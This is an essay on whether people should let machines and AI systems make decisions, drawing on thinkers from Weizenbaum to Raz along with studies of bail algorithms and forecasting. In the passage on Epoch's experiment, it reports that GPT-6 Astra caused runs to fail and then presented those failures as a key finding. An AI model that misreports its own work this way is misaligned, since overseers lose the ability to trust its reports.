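Weizenbaum's comparison with lobotomy is weaker than it seems. Lobotomy damages the patient, so a doctor who considers all its effects has a reason to reject it that McCarthy could accept. If machine therapy taught patients to think of themselves as objects, that would be a bad effect too, and researchers could look for it by questioning patients before and after treatment. Weizenbaum says the therapy "necessarily" does this but offers no evidence. His secretary wanted privacy, as people do with someone they confide in, and nothing suggests that ELIZA made her feel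 like a thing. She may have been deluded about what she was talking to, but that is a different objection.

McCarthy also distrusted the book's moral tone. Weizenbaum had written that anyone with a firm sense of their own identity does not need to be told how to act. McCarthy found this menacing because a priesthood would have to apply it to particular cases. Weizenbaum replied that he had meant the opposite, that nobody needs experts on moral questions. Still, once people agree to keep some tasks from computers, somebody has to decide which ones. Weizenbaum held that a person is dehumanised whenever others treat him as less than a whole person, but this principle does not settle whether checking payroll records should be one of those tasks.

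Two days later McCarthy wrote *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). Others were less partisan. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), Ben Kuipers found important concerns in the book but thought its harsh accusations against artificial intelligence researchers obscured them. Sarasin (2022) reread the book decades later and thought it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory.

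Susienka develops Weizenbaum's point about grounds, which would stand even if a machine therapist were good enough to settle his fears about patients. She argues that a defendant is entitled to "recognition respect", which in her account requires a person who appreciates what the sentence means for this particular life and takes responsibility for imposing it. A clerk who reads out a program's conclusion does not provide it. She also gives a more practical reason for having a human judge. Applying a law to the person in front of her repeatedly confronts a judge with the question of whether the law is a good one, and this does not happen when a program predicts what judges would decide. However, a judge who hurries through forty cases in a morning may not consider that question either.

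### Smith on reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues that such a program lacks judgement. He calls what computers do "reckoning", skilful calculation by a system that does not care what its symbols stand for. Judgement, as he uses the word, requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone with judgement holds herself answerable to how things are, and notices when the categories on a form do not fit the case. A program can compare two figures labelled "income", but an officer with judgement knows that they stand for somebody's wages and wonders why an employer would pay the same month twice.

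Smith's objection still applies to a system that "judges well" only in the sense that its answers are correct, since a reckoner can be right without caring. It would not apply to a system that had judgement in his sense. Smith did not rule out that engineers might one day build such a system, although he thought existing methods were not leading there.

Critics can fairly say that this picture idealises human judgement. Many officers just follow the form late in the day, and a family has little reason to prefer their inattention to careful arithmetic, especially where programs make fewer errors. Smith's answer is that judgement is a standard people aspire to and often miss. That seems right, but it means the argument supports demanding judgement from officers and giving them time for it, not preferring an officer who has none to a program. Smith also worried that people who are impressed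 by reckoning will come to expect only reckoning from one another, which is close to Anders's complaint about taking machines as the standard for human beings.

### Chiang on moral advice from language models

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang restated the case in *The Atlantic* in June 2026. His essay, *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*, is mainly about consciousness and responds to the "constitution" in which the company Anthropic describes the values it intends for its language model, Claude. But Chiang also argues that a machine that answers ethical dilemmas with verdicts encourages people to stop deciding instead of helping them decide, and that a company that presents its product as having a moral centre offers customers a way to "abdicate their responsibilities".

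One of Chiang's premises is that language models cannot reason morally. He argues that moral reasoning depends on emotion and on a history of making decisions, seeing how they affect others, and living with other people's decisions. He says a model has no such history and can only rephrase what people have written, and that emotions require a body with stress hormones. Ingram objects in *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?* that completely paralysed patients have turned out to have rich inner lives, but this is a weak counterexample because they still have bodies. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* makes the better objection that a mechanical description of how a model calculates cannot show that it lacks experience.

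Neither reply addresses accountability. Chiang notes that even a conscious program could not go to prison or pay a fine. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, accepts that language models can reason but denies that anyone can hold them responsible, because they cannot make amends or bear a penalty. If that is right, even a model with excellent moral judgement could not share the blame for its advice. The user would remain responsible for acting on that advice, and the company might be responsible as well. Some harms might still fall into a responsibility gap.

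Chiang goes too far when he writes that people who delegate a decision to a language model are always trying to off-load accountability for it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to tell her dying father the truth, and does what it suggests, may simply trust its advice and still feel responsible for the decision. Elsewhere in the essay he argues more carefully that a person who has read about the question or asked other people is more likely to remember that the decision is hers than one who consults a program marketed as a superhuman genius. Psychologists could test that claim, but Chiang gives no evidence for it.

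He also worries about the long-term effects on people. He says that off-loading work such as writing code may weaken the mind, but off-loading ethical decisions will weaken moral reasoning, which is worse. A wiser machine would not remove this worry and might add to it, since users would have fewer occasions to correct the machine. They would still need moral reasoning to judge whether the machine is wise, and Kant would add that they need it to be adults.

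In an interview published in Norwegian by Gamereactor as *Science fiction-forfatteren Ted Chiang har allerede avvist den romantiserte forestillingen*, Chiang said that there are valid arguments both for and against trusting a machine that decides better than people. He thinks that people now face a different question, whether to let Amazon make their decisions, and he sees no good philosophical argument for doing so. This objection concerns whose purposes the system serves. Greater accuracy might even make matters worse, because the owner could do more with a system that judged better.

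## Whether technology can be trusted to serve human good

Chiang sees no good reason to let Amazon make people's decisions. A defender of technology could reply that his complaint is about Amazon, since the effects of a tool depend on who uses it. On this view, known as instrumentalism, technology is a neutral means, and people deserve all the credit or blame for what they do with it. Techno-optimists go further and expect technology to improve human life if governments mostly leave it alone. Many people hold both beliefs, but if technology is neutral, an optimist has to explain why it would tend to do good.

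### Andreessen's case for trust

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) says he thinks markets steer technology toward what people want. He calls technology a lever for making more with less. He reasons that sellers who offer things people don't want must change or close, so the inventions that survive are, on the whole, those that buyers value. His evidence is mostly historical. People suffered from hunger, darkness, cold and pandemics, and they invented high-yield farming, electric light, indoor heating and vaccines. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create.

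Andreessen denies being a utopian. He prefers the knowledge of people close to a problem to the plans of distant experts, and he insists that people are the masters of technology. He accepts part of the charge of abdication. He writes that it is "undoubtedly true" that machines remove choice from our lives by making decisions for us, but he argues that the freedom that comes with material abundance more than offsets the loss. Someone who no longer has to carry water and wash clothes by hand all day has probably gained more choices than a credit-scoring program takes away.

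That is a strong argument about totals, but it does little for the person who bears the loss. A family that loses its benefits because of a payroll error doesn't get its choices back when strangers grow richer. Nordhaus's figure divides the gains from inventions between innovators and everyone else, and doesn't measure who suffers the harms. The history also doesn't show what technology does when left alone, because governments were regulating drugs, factories and sewage for much of that time. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026) reissued a conversation about the essay. Its summary claims only that technology "can be" a force for growth, progress and abundance, which hardly any critic would deny.

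### Ellul on efficiency

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul thought that the search for efficient methods had displaced the choice of what to use them for. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, he used "technique" to mean any method people have worked out rationally for the greatest efficiency. The term covers advertising campaigns and filing systems as well as assembly lines.

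Ellul's argument starts from an end that everybody accepts, such as justice or happiness. Because people assume they know what it means, they stop discussing it and look for the best way to achieve it. They can settle arguments about methods by measuring results, but not arguments about justice, so they spend their effort on methods. In passages that the American political theorist Langdon Winner quotes in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Ellul says that words like "justice" then serve only to justify measures that have nothing to do with them. People still appear to choose between methods, but if Ellul is right, they have given up the decision before any machine takes it over, because they always pick the most efficient method and a machine could do that for them.

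A benefits office might compare two fraud-detection programs and buy the one that catches more fraud for the money, without anyone asking whether it should stop a family's payments on suspicion alone. Ellul describes such decisions well, but he is wrong that nobody chooses a goal when making them. One program may catch more fraud while the other wrongly suspends fewer families, so which is more efficient depends on the measure. Whoever picks the measure has chosen a goal, perhaps without noticing, and a colleague who notices can reopen that choice.

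Ellul's contemporaries already suspected him of exaggerating. Matlack (2014), in *Confronting the Technological Society*, describes a conference at which the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of Ellul's paper but complained that he made technology a "Frankenstein's monster". Such fatalism can help bring about what it predicts, because an official who thinks automation is inevitable won't spend much time asking whether to buy it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that when influential people believe that technology drives history, their belief has real consequences even if it is false.

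### Winner on snowmobiles and examinations

Winner borrowed heavily from Ellul but insisted that he was not describing an occult force. One of his main examples is the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile there for fishing trips. The herders soon adopted the machines, which let them complete the annual roundup in a single operation. They stopped staying with the animals all winter because they no longer needed to.

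The reindeer, which had been fairly tame, went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because running from the machines strained pregnant females. Families needed cash for snowmobiles and fuel, and many sold their animals and gave up herding. Some became wage labourers, and others were unemployed, which nobody in their society had been before. Those who did well bought washing machines and telephones, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became unequal.

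Each herder had made a sensible choice about his own work. But once the reindeer were wild, only organised groups of snowmobiles could round them up, so a family that preferred skis could hardly go back to the old way. Pelto did not attribute everything to the snowmobile, since some people had more of the skills that the new economy rewarded. Winner calls such a process technological drift. It is hard to accuse the Skolts of abdication, because the community never had one decision about its whole way of life to hand over, only many small ones about herding.

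Winner is harder on industrial societies. He says that the unintended consequences of their inventions are "not not intended", meaning that planners seldom try to prevent them. Planners expect innovation to bring welcome surprises and accept the unwelcome ones that come with them, like Dupuy's engineers, who want their systems to surprise them. For example, city governments could have predicted that traffic would get louder and limited the noise before it damaged anyone's health. This comes closer to abdication, since people who could look ahead prefer not to. Those who will suffer often can't object in time, because they don't yet know that they have anything to lose.

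Winner also describes reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He illustrates it with American college entrance tests. Schools set out to educate students, and colleges need to compare thousands of applicants. A computer can score them all cheaply, but only on what they can show by filling in squares during a four-hour examination. Because so much depends on the score, students and teachers prepare for what the test covers, and Winner says that many high-school seniors spent most of their time on this preparation. The test did not measure writing. An official of the testing organisation reported teachers saying that if the College Board didn't require writing, schools wouldn't value it and teachers wouldn't demand it. Eventually, a school with rising scores counts as a good school even if its students write worse than before, although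 nobody decided that writing was unimportant.

Winner cites an official's remark and a widespread worry, which are not enough to show that the tests made students write worse. Later events support him in part. The College Board added an essay to its main test, the SAT, in 2005, so people could correct the measure once they saw the problem. But Les Perelman, who ran a writing programme at MIT, examined sample essays the Board had published and found that longer ones scored higher almost regardless of whether their facts were right, which gave students a reason to pad their essays. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most students in 2021.

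The same thing could happen in the benefits office. The program measures how well two income figures match, and the office can easily count suspensions and files cleared. After a few years, managers may think of a good officer as a fast one, though the office exists to pay families what they are due. This could happen even if nobody there felt inferior to the program or wanted relief from deciding.

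If Winner is right, Andreessen can't rely on buyers to steer technology. A market serves people's wants, but large companies influence those wants through advertising and product design, and they lobby the governments that regulate them. An organisation that has finished its work may also look for new work to justify its existence, as Winner thinks NASA did after the moon landings. Most people also don't control the systems they depend on. Someone who switches on a lamp benefits from the grid but has no say in how it works or what it is for. Still, Winner underrates markets. He accepts John Kenneth Galbraith's argument that companies such as General Motors largely control their markets, yet General Motors lost customers to Japanese carmakers for decades and went bankrupt in 2009.

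### Heidegger on people as a resource

Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, accepts that it is "correct" to define technology as a means to human ends. But he thinks this definition misses what is distinctive about modern technology, a way of seeing he calls Enframing. People who see this way take everything as "standing-reserve", stock available to order up and use. They see a forest as timber and the Rhine as a supply of water power. Heidegger writes that Enframing is "nothing on the order of a machine", so someone with only a pencil and a ledger can do it.

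People also see one another as resources. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) gives as examples the phrase "human resources" and the holidays people take to "recharge" so that they can be more productive when they return. According to Plunkett (2024), Heidegger mainly objects that this attitude crowds out every other and prevents people from understanding nature as anything but a resource. Heidegger adds that the attitude hides that it is only one way of seeing, so people don't notice that they have lost anything.

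More human control wouldn't solve this problem. An officer may check every wage slip and overrule the score whenever it is wrong, and still think of the family only as a file to clear and of herself as staff capacity. Heidegger even regards the demand for control as a symptom. He says the will to master technology becomes more urgent the more technology threatens to slip from human control.

People switch between ways of seeing more easily than Heidegger allows. A ward sister treats nurses and beds as resources when she draws up the night rota, and ten minutes later sits down with a frightened patient. His theory also erases differences that matter. In a 1949 lecture he said that mechanised agriculture was "in essence the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Anyone who can say that cannot distinguish an office that reviews its program's decisions from one that doesn't, and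 the charge of abdication depends on such distinctions.

### Feenberg's boilers and Verbeek's ultrasound scans

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg thinks Ellul and Heidegger are wrong to treat technology as having a fixed essence, which leaves people able only to submit or withdraw. In *Critical Theory of Technology*, he distinguishes instrumental theories, which treat technology as neutral, from "substantive" theories like theirs, and defends a third kind, critical theory. According to this theory, designers build particular people's interests and values into a device, and later users assume the design was technically necessary. If other people gain a say in the design, they can build in other values.

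One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, boilers on American steamboats kept exploding and killing passengers. Owners resisted the cost of safer ones, and passengers went on buying tickets. In 1852 Congress imposed strict rules on construction and inspection, and engineers came to regard the safer design as part of the definition of a boiler. His other well-known example is Minitel, a network of home terminals that the French telephone authority introduced in the 1980s so that people could look up information. Users turned it into a way to message strangers, which its planners had not intended.

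The history of boiler regulation is a problem for Ellul, because legislators put lives ahead of cheap steam, and equally for Andreessen, because the market had not made boilers safe. It is less of a problem for Winner, who said that people usually act too late, not that they couldn't redesign things. Boilers had been exploding for more than thirty years before Congress passed an effective law, and a community like the Skolts might not have had that long.

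The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) that technology has always shaped how people perceive the world and act in it. He therefore rejects an assumption behind many of these criticisms, that people made their own choices until technology interfered. For example, an ultrasound scan shows a foetus as a separate individual and a possible patient. Parents who learn of an abnormality may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, and even declining the scan is now a decision. The scan gives parents a grave choice they did not have before, whereas critics who charge abdication expect technology to take choices away. Verbeek draws on Bruno Latour and Don Ihde, who also denied that people and their tools can be neatly separated.

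Verbeek's argument is a good answer to anyone who wants choices free of all outside influence. Winner says that the wants large companies create are real but not "autonomous", and Verbeek could reply that no one's wants have ever been autonomous. But even if technology always shapes choice, it can also corrupt it. Other people shape everyone's beliefs from childhood, yet lying to someone is different from teaching her. Likewise, a scan that leaves parents better informed differs from a screen that shows an officer only a score and a stop button. Verbeek largely agrees, since he wants designers to anticipate how their products will influence people and to take responsibility for that influence.

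### *Magnifica humanitas* and Catholic teaching

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI. In *Magnifica humanitas*, which he presented at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, he pleads for guardrails so that AI eases inequality and poverty instead of making them worse (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He evidently does not expect AI to help the poor if left alone, but believes people can still direct it, whereas Ellul came close to thinking it was too late to direct technology. Still, an instrumentalist could make the same plea, since people put guards on neutral tools too.

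Leo's predecessor Francis wrote in *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, that the products of technology are not neutral, because they create a framework that conditions how people live and serves the interests of powerful groups (paragraph 107). He added that it has become almost inconceivable to use technology as a mere instrument (paragraph 108), though people still have the freedom to limit and direct it (paragraph 112). The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), warns users not to become overly dependent on AI for their decisions. It holds that only humans are moral agents, so those who use a system remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it.

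Little of this requires religious belief. Francis's argument about frameworks is close to Winner's, and a reader can test it against snowmobiles and examinations. An atheist can agree that AI may deepen poverty, or that a program can't be held responsible for a decision. Theology matters most to the account of human dignity. The Church teaches that God created every person in his own image, so nobody's worth depends on what they can do, and a machine that does it better doesn't reduce that worth. Kant reached a similar conclusion from the human capacity for moral reasoning. But a secular reader who relies on Kant has to explain why people who have lost that capacity, or never had it, are worth just as much.

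## The case for letting systems decide

Catholic teaching holds that a machine's superior skill does not reduce a person's worth, but that skill may still be a reason for the person to let the machine decide. Suppose a program in a benefits office gets 97 files in 100 right, and an officer working alone gets 90. If she insists on deciding for herself, seven more families in every hundred get the wrong decision. The psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl argued in 1996 that when a prediction has serious consequences for somebody else, using the less accurate of two methods is unethical as well as irrational. If they are right, it is irresponsible for the officer to refuse to hand over the file.

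### Clinicians and formulas

Meehl had started this argument with a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about twenty studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same thing, such as whether students would pass a course or parolees would reoffend. The experts combined the information in their heads, while the formulas combined it by a fixed rule. In all but one of the studies, the formulas did about as well as the experts or better.

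Later reviews confirmed this on a larger scale. Grove and colleagues (2000) reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a little under half of them, experts were more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the rest. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) put the advantage at about 13%.

Lewis Goldberg's 1970 work helps explain the result. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and then built a formula for each clinician that imitated her judgements. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician. It used no information that she lacked, but it applied her policy to every patient in the same way, and she did not.

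An average advantage of 10% is modest, and because formulas and experts tied so often, the best argument for a formula was often that it cost less. Meehl also saw that a formula can miss a decisive fact. If an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg, nobody should stick with the equation. The employer's double entry of a month's wages is the same kind of fact. But experts tend to see such exceptions where there are none, so letting them overrule a formula whenever they like can reduce accuracy overall.

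### Bail in New York

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied a higher-stakes decision in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers had records of about 758,000 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They used part of the data to train a program to predict missed court dates from the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record. They then tested it on cases left out of the training data.

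Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court, which makes it hard to compare a program with a judge. The researchers got round this by using the fact that judges received similar mixes of cases but released very different shares of defendants. They took the defendants released by the most lenient judges, because the later behaviour of those defendants was on record. The program then picked the riskiest of them to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. With the same number of extra people jailed, the program would have prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges did.

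In the simulation, the program could have either cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear. The program could also have made gains while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail.

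A judge who knows these figures and changes nothing bears some responsibility for keeping people in jail who could safely be at home. However, the figures come from a simulation, and a court that adopted the program might not get the full benefit because judges could ignore it. A city would also have to choose between the two headline results, using the program's accuracy to reduce either missed court dates or the number of people in jail. Predictions can't determine how great a risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted.

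### Forecasts and office work in 2026

Meehl's formulas and the bail program both needed records of many similar cases, but systems built on language models now also forecast single events. In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a comparison with 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, and the organisers compared the professionals as a team with the ten best bots.

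Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led the following round by only 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Individually they still look stronger, since four of the ten beat every bot, but they held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

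AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extrapolated since then. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that a system anchored to market prices will move whenever the market overreacts. The firm also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, which has since almost disappeared.

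When people and machines are about equally accurate, speed and cost matter more in choosing between them. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by someone who has worked with an AI forecasting company, says that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. It also says that the real difficulty may be working out how to use forecasts in decisions. For example, a minister who knows that a ceasefire has a 30% chance of collapsing still has to decide whether to send troops.

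Systems do worse at work that is harder to specify. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its staff's tasks and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that a human colleague would have had to correct or reject every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed other models too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch did drop one task, making a basic chart, because a model could now usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

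*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a further round in November, in which none of six models met the standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

These weaknesses are a good reason to leave open-ended decisions to people for now, but a poor basis for a lasting principle, because an objection based only on errors gets weaker as each new model makes fewer of them.

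### Raz's test for authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of when one person should follow another's directives also fits machines well. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. When two people bring a dispute to an arbitrator, for example, she should base her ruling on the considerations that already applied to them, and her ruling then replaces their own judgment of them. If they treated the ruling as one more factor to weigh, they would lose the benefit of having an arbitrator.

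Suppose, for example, that the officer and the program are both right on the same 88 of 100 files and both wrong on one. They disagree on the other 11, where the program is right on nine and the officer on two. The program therefore makes 97 correct decisions and the officer 90. If she overrules the program whenever they disagree, the office gets only 90 files right. She would do better to follow it every time, even when it looks wrong to her.

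She would do better still if she could pick out the two files where she is right. Raz distinguishes great mistakes from clear ones, which a person can spot without going through the whole problem again. For example, a long sum of whole numbers must be wrong if the answer is a fraction. A month of wages entered twice is nearly as easy to spot once the officer opens the slips. She can therefore defer to the program on how suspicious a pattern of income is and still correct the duplicated month.

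A fraud score is closer to expert advice than to an order, but Raz applies similar reasoning to experts. An office that tells its staff to follow the score is also claiming authority in the ordinary sense. Raz's test rules out some accurate systems too. The officer's reasons include paying families what they are due. If the agency tunes the program to save money, following it may not help her pay them correctly, however well it predicts. Chiang's objection to letting Amazon decide rests on the same point.

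It can be hard to check whether a system passes this test. Someone must have investigated the files by other means to know that the program is right 97 times in 100. Courts record who turned up and forecasters learn what happened, but there is no similar record of whether a daughter was right to tell her dying father the truth. People can compare her decision with a chatbot's advice only by using their own moral judgement, which the chatbot is supposed to improve on.

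Whether someone should defer to a program can also depend on the person and change over time. A new recruit may have good reason to defer when an officer with twenty years' experience does not. If the officer defers anyway and her skill fades, she will eventually have good reason to defer too, even though the program has not improved.

Raz accepted a further limit on deference, for matters in which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Choosing whom to marry is an obvious candidate, even if a program could predict happy marriages better than the couple could. He gave no formula for identifying these matters, and much of the dispute about deference is about how many there are. For the judge, bail can hardly be one of them, because she cannot ask a defendant to spend months in jail for the sake of her independence. The defendant might prefer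 a human judge, but that is Susienka's argument about what people owe the defendant, not an argument about the judge's autonomy.

### Handing over the most important decisions

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) takes the case for deference about as far as it can go, arguing that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The essay is a utilitarian blogger's personal guest post for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It argues that AI systems could be more virtuous than people, far more intelligent, and quick enough to keep up with very rapid technological change. They should also be "philosophically reflective", ready to revise their values in response to good arguments.

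Much of the argument concerns moral error. Nearly every past society practised some grave injustice that its members accepted, so ours probably does too. The author suspects that we neglect the suffering of wild animals and fears that we will neglect digital minds, conscious programs that could one day vastly outnumber people. The author argues that advice from AI wouldn't be enough, because people seldom act on moral conclusions they find strange or inconvenient. The essay compares a human veto over a wiser system to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion.

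The author argues that before a handover, people should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming against them. The systems should be good at philosophy, hold stable preferences without locking in their present values, and be intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They should first prove themselves on smaller matters, such as running a company, and for a period people should make the largest decisions in consultation with them. The author considers present-day Claude too incoherent to be president. To prevent a power grab, governments might act only on plans that leading models from several companies all endorse.

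The author responds to the objection that this would disenfranchise humanity by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives, and that denying political rights to huge numbers of digital minds would disenfranchise far more beings. People might also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. But voters can remove their representatives, and the argument about digital minds works only if such minds exist and have interests. Given the numbers involved, the author needs only a modest probability that they do, but this will not persuade people who distrust arguments from tiny chances of enormous benefits.

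The chess comparison applies less well to the purposes of a civilisation, because people disagree about what winning would be. Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, and the rules settle who has won. The officer's 97 and 90 are similar, since habitually overruling the system measurably reduces accuracy. The author suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether a system is better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers disagree with one another on the questions they want answered. The author also proposes that, once people are confident of the system's ability, they ask it whether it has found moral truths or only opinions it likes, but trusting its answer depends entirely on that earlier confidence.

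Two parts of the proposal are also in tension. If the handover comes early, the author would like people to have a legal process for taking power back, which would make it delegation and not abdication. But people are most likely to use that process when a system does something they find morally outrageous, such as spending heavily on wild animals, and those are the cases in which the author most wants the system to prevail. A right to take back everything at once would still give the beginner a veto.

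In *AI #197*, a newsletter from late 2026, thezvi observes that many people have now declared themselves against "handoverism". He agrees, but adds that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", since strong pressures would favour a handover and the known alternatives look worse. This is a reason to doubt that anyone should build such systems soon, but it doesn't make it right to hand power to them.

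### Self-authorship

The Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people to build AI for human flourishing, replies to arguments of this kind in *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*. The title comes from a 2024 joke about schoolboys who carried Claude everywhere and constantly asked it what to do, which hundreds of people online then adopted in earnest. The essay grants that people neglect distant suffering, hold confused moral views, fail to cooperate and often frustrate their own wishes, but it rejects the conclusion that they should defer. It argues that people make a good life by choosing, struggling and learning from mistakes, and that even perfect results would leave them undeveloped if somebody else had done that work.

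This is the value claim again, with the emphasis on the person who decides. It is most persuasive when that person also bears the consequences. A young man who lets Claude choose his degree, his city and his friends may end up content but have little idea of what he cares about. The institute says that the freedom to choose badly is part of what makes choice meaningful, and accepts that some failures will end badly. But a bail judge cannot offer this argument to a man she wrongly jails, and self-authorship does little to justify the benefits officer's seven extra mistakes, because these decisions affect other people's lives.

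The argument needs a limit even within one's own life. People can make deferring part of a life they have chosen, as a monk does when he takes a vow of obedience, or a runner does when she hires a coach and follows instructions. The Cosmos Institute itself takes a milder view in *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*. Autopilot makes corrections that pilots once made by hand, but pilots still know how to fly, and people use their judgement to design and supervise the system. The institute worries that people who no longer practise deliberation will keep the status of autonomous adults but lose the habits.

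This shows that deference involves a loss, but the institute needs a stronger premise to show that it is wrong. It argues that gains elsewhere cannot compensate for a loss of autonomy, because some goods are too different to measure on the same scale. But if no scale can compare autonomy with health, nobody can say that autonomy outweighs health, either. People do choose between them. A patient with a failing heart may accept years of strict instructions from her doctors in order to see her children grow up, and it would be odd to tell her that she had made a mistake about value.

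Deference looks wrong, not just disadvantageous, in a smaller group of cases where the point of the act is that a particular person decides. For example, if a man asks a program whether he is sorry and reads out its answer, the program hasn't improved his apology. Marriage vows are similar, and votes may be too. Greater accuracy wouldn't make deference acceptable in these cases, but they are too few to support a general objection to letting systems decide.

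### Learning when the machine makes no mistakes

Yao defends human judgement even while assuming an AI that carries out every task flawlessly once people have set its goals and limits, and asks what people would still need to learn. However accurate the AI, a city would still have to decide whether to favour fast traffic, safe pedestrians or cheap housing. A benefits agency could classify every family correctly under a rule the families could not challenge. People would therefore still have to learn the capacities whose loss, in Yao's view, turns delegation into abdication.

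The loss Yao fears is hard to notice because the visible work improves. A student hands in a better essay but can't explain its main claim. Each time people successfully delegate a task, they also lose a chance to practise, and they discover the loss only when they need to challenge something. Yao doesn't conclude that people should keep every chore. Needless paperwork excludes those who have little time or money. But having to state a goal before asking a system to pursue it, or to face a counterargument before submitting a claim, can teach judgement.

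This is a better argument than self-authorship for decisions that affect others, because the capacities protect the families as well as the officer. But it permits a great deal of deference. The agency could let a flawless program handle every file, provided that officers, lawyers and claimants could still question the rule and get it changed. Yao opposes delegation that destroys those capacities, and a society could pay to maintain them, much as airlines pay for pilots to practise in simulators. People can therefore limit the loss, though an agency that refused to pay for this would be doing something wrong.

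Yao's perfect machine also has, by definition, no authority to choose purposes. Bentham's Bulldog would give it that authority, so Yao's assumption excludes the most radical proposal without refuting it. One can still reply that someone has to judge whether a system is good enough at moral reasoning to take over. Bentham's Bulldog assigns part of that job to human philosophers, who can do it only if people keep learning to argue about ethics. The legal right to take power back depends on the same education, because it is of little use to people who can no longer tell when they ought to exercise it.

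## Tests for telling delegation from abdication

Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether people who could formally take a decision back from a system still have real control over that decision. Some tests apply to the person using the system and others to the whole organisation, so the same benefits office can pass one test and fail another.

### Mühlhoff on what a prompt hands over

Mühlhoff's 2026 article *From delegation to moral abdication* classifies uses of large language models by the user's prompts rather than by sector or general level of risk. He calls prompts "delegation artifacts" because they show how the user has divided the work. A teacher can use the same chat window to hand over a search, by asking for a list of the spelling mistakes in an essay, or a judgement, by asking what grade the essay deserves.

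The two dimensions of his classification, judgement and control over the model's knowledge, can vary separately. Suppose the teacher pastes in the essay and her marking scheme and asks for the passages that bear on each criterion. She delegates little judgement and can check every passage. If she asks whether the pupil has the date of a battle right, she still delegates little judgement, but the answer comes from what the model learned in training. If she supplies a detailed scheme and lets the model decide whether the argument is convincing, she controls the sources but delegates the judgement. When she asks for a grade without supplying a scheme, she delegates the judgement and also gives up control over the knowledge behind it.

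Mühlhoff holds that people use a system as a tool only if they control the knowledge base, judge independently and can justify the result. He applies this test to automated grading and to the termination of contracts by public authorities. He argues that in both cases, interfaces and official descriptions can hide how much judgement people have delegated.

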